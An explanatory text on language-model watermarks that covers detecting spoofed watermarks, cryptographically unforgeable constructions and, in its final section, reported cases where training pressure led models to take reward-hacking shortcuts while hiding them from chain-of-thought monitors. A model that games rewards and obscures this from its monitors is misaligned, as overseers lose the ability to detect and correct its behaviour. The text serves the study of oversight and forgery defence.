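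An AUROC well below 0.5 means spoofed texts usually had fewer green tokens than unwatermarked ones. An unusually low score might therefore be a sign of tampering, though a tester would have to calibrate a separate test for low scores.

The watermark survives paraphrasing less well than its AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81 suggests. If scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, that range corresponds to catching only about 4% to 14% of paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate. Training and testing also used the same kinds of harmful edit, reversing sentiment and adding hate speech. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the watermark would disappear after a different kind of harmful edit, such as changing a drug dose from 5 mg to 50 mg.

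### Traces of a learned forgery

A more ambitious forger studies many watermarked replies and writes new texts on any subject that carry the watermark. These forgeries can harm a provider's reputation or, if each user has a separate key, incriminate a particular user. They also let people who did use a model claim that somebody forged the watermark.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, found that such forgeries leave traces. A forger can learn whether a token is green in a given context only if that context appeared often enough in the replies they collected. They may know whether "States" is green after "United", but not whether the second word of a rare pair is green. Green tokens in forged text are therefore concentrated in common phrases, whereas the real watermarking software has the key and can favour green tokens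 equally well after rare words.

In their test, the null hypothesis is that the watermark is genuine, so a false positive means the provider calls a genuine text a forgery. The provider, who has the key, marks each token as green (1) or red (0) and looks up how common the token and its context are in ordinary web text. The test statistic S is the correlation between colour and frequency. If the two are independent, √T·S approximately follows a standard normal distribution for a text of T tokens. A correlation of 0.1 over 1,000 tokens gives a z-score of 3.2.

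Genuine text doesn't quite satisfy that condition. Common phrases often leave the model only one likely next token, which the watermark can't influence, so they may contain fewer green tokens than the rest of the text. To correct for this, the provider gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, has it write a watermarked continuation, and compares the two correlations:

Z = (S_suspect − S_new) / √(1/T_suspect + 1/T_new).

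The new continuation provides an estimate of the correlation expected from a genuine text with the same beginning. With 1,000 tokens in each text, a difference of 0.12 between the two correlations gives a Z of about 2.7.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried this on two forgery methods. One compares token frequencies in watermarked and human text, and the other trains a new model to imitate the watermarked one. All the forgeries had already passed the watermark detector. The table shows the share of forgeries that the test identified at a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

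| Forgery method | Watermark's context | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | 1 token | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Token frequencies | 2 tokens | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Token frequencies | 3 tokens | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1 token | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 2 tokens | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

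The three-token watermark was stronger than the others, so its row isn't directly comparable. The imitation method couldn't reliably forge that watermark at all.

Measured false positive rates were at most 1% when the nominal rate was 1%, and between 3% and 7% when it was 5%. These rates are less certain for long texts, because each setting had only about 330 samples of 3,000 tokens, and a 1% rate would produce only about three false positives among them. Each sample joined several outputs of 50 to 400 tokens, so the test suits a batch of texts from one source better than a single essay.

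At 500 tokens with a two-token context, the test misses 84% of frequency-based forgeries, so finding no traces of forgery is hardly any evidence that the text is genuine. At 3,000 tokens it misses only 9%, and finding no traces is about 11 times as likely for a genuine watermark as for a forged one. With a 1% false positive rate, a provider could wrongly disown about one genuine text in a hundred, and a provider accused of producing a harmful text has an interest in doing so.

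The second readout could separate these forgeries from genuine texts with the same detector score because the forgers had matched the number of green tokens but not their arrangement. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that forgers who learn the watermark more adaptively may avoid these traces. Their test assumes that the key hasn't leaked, and it probably wouldn't catch piggyback spoofing, because most of the text is still genuine. They found that the test kept its intended false positive rate on genuine texts edited by people, so it treats lightly edited text as genuine.

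### Watermarks that resist forgery by design

In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) try to rule out forgery with a proof. Their definitions use a rule Φ for when two texts are close, for example when they differ in at most 10% of positions. An attacker submits a text t, and V(t) = 1 means the detector accepts it.

| Property | What the attacker has | What the attacker cannot do |
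|---|---|---|
| Soundness | No information that depends on the keys | Write a text that the detector accepts |
| Robustness | Watermarked replies to any prompts, and access to the detector | Stay close to one of those replies and make the detector reject the text |
| Unforgeability | The same as for robustness | Write a text far from all those replies that the detector accepts |

Formally, robustness requires that for every efficient attacker,

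P(t contains a passage of length ℓ that is Φ-close to a reply the attacker received, and V(t) = 0)

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ, which sets the strength of the keys, increases. Unforgeability requires the same of

P(V(t) = 1, and t contains no passage of length ℓ′ that is Φ-close to any reply the attacker received).

Together they mean that the detector accepts any text that contains an approximate copy of something the watermarked model wrote, and almost no other text.

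Soundness is too weak against a forger because it covers only people who have never seen watermarked text. Unforgeability covers forgers who have seen such text, as well as honest people who read a model's reply and then write something very different.

Ordinary digital signatures prevent forgery but conflict with robustness, because changing a single bit of a signed text makes the signature invalid. Lin and colleagues therefore built signatures that tolerate small changes:

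1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The software calculates a short fingerprint of the block and signs the fingerprint with an ordinary digital signature. Comparing two fingerprints reveals whether the blocks behind them are close.
3. The software hides the fingerprint and its signature in the next block, using steganography that survives small changes.
4. It repeats this for each further block.

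The detector extracts a fingerprint from each block, checks its signature, and compares the fingerprint with the block before it. A forger would have to break the digital signature to create a new signed fingerprint. If the forger instead copies a genuine one and attaches it to a very different block, the comparison fails.

The comparison has to remain reliable against an opponent who knows how the fingerprint works. Lin and colleagues point out that trained networks can fail this requirement. In earlier work, researchers easily found pairs of images that looked different but produced similar network outputs. Liu and colleagues' mapping model is also a trained network, and they tested its response to reversed meanings with edits that nobody had designed to fool it.

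The construction is undetectable without the keys, robust and unforgeable, but it handles only substitutions. Deleting one token at the start of a text shifts everything after it, so the blocks no longer line up. The proof also assumes that the model's output is random enough to hide the signatures, and it relies on standard assumptions about hash functions and signatures. The version with a secret detection key tolerates changes to a fixed share of each block, if a well-known problem about solving equations with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. In the version that anyone can check, the tolerated share shrinks as the blocks get longer. Acceptance guarantees that every block is close to the model's reply, except the last one. Lin and colleagues give proofs but report no tests on an actual language model.

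Unforgeability in this sense doesn't stop piggyback spoofing. If an edit turns "problem-solver" into "troublemaker" and changes little else, the text is still close to the original, and the detector has to accept it. But the construction can recover the original wording of every block except the last, so anyone checking the altered text could see what the model wrote and judge who was responsible for the insult.

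### Training that hides a signal as a side effect

Training can make a readout unreliable even when nobody intends it to. If a model's reward depends on a readout, training may change what the readout picks up without changing the underlying behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward R and mentioning it in the written reasoning incurs a penalty P. A model that takes the shortcut then gets R − P if it mentions it and R if it doesn't. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it, even if the penalty was meant to discourage the shortcut.

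Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

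In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, mentions stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the drop.

A monitor that only counted mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Paraphrasing the reasoning would have left this wrong result unchanged, because a monitor that finds no mention of a shortcut in the original should find none in the paraphrases either. A second measure, based on the solutions, moved in the opposite direction.

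A model's written reasoning may become less informative even if it is left out of the reward. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT is short for chain of thought, or written reasoning) warns that penalties on the final output alone can have this effect. In one of its experiments, the model could complete a task only by cheating, and a second model, which was not shown the reasoning, penalised it for mentioning the cheating in its output.
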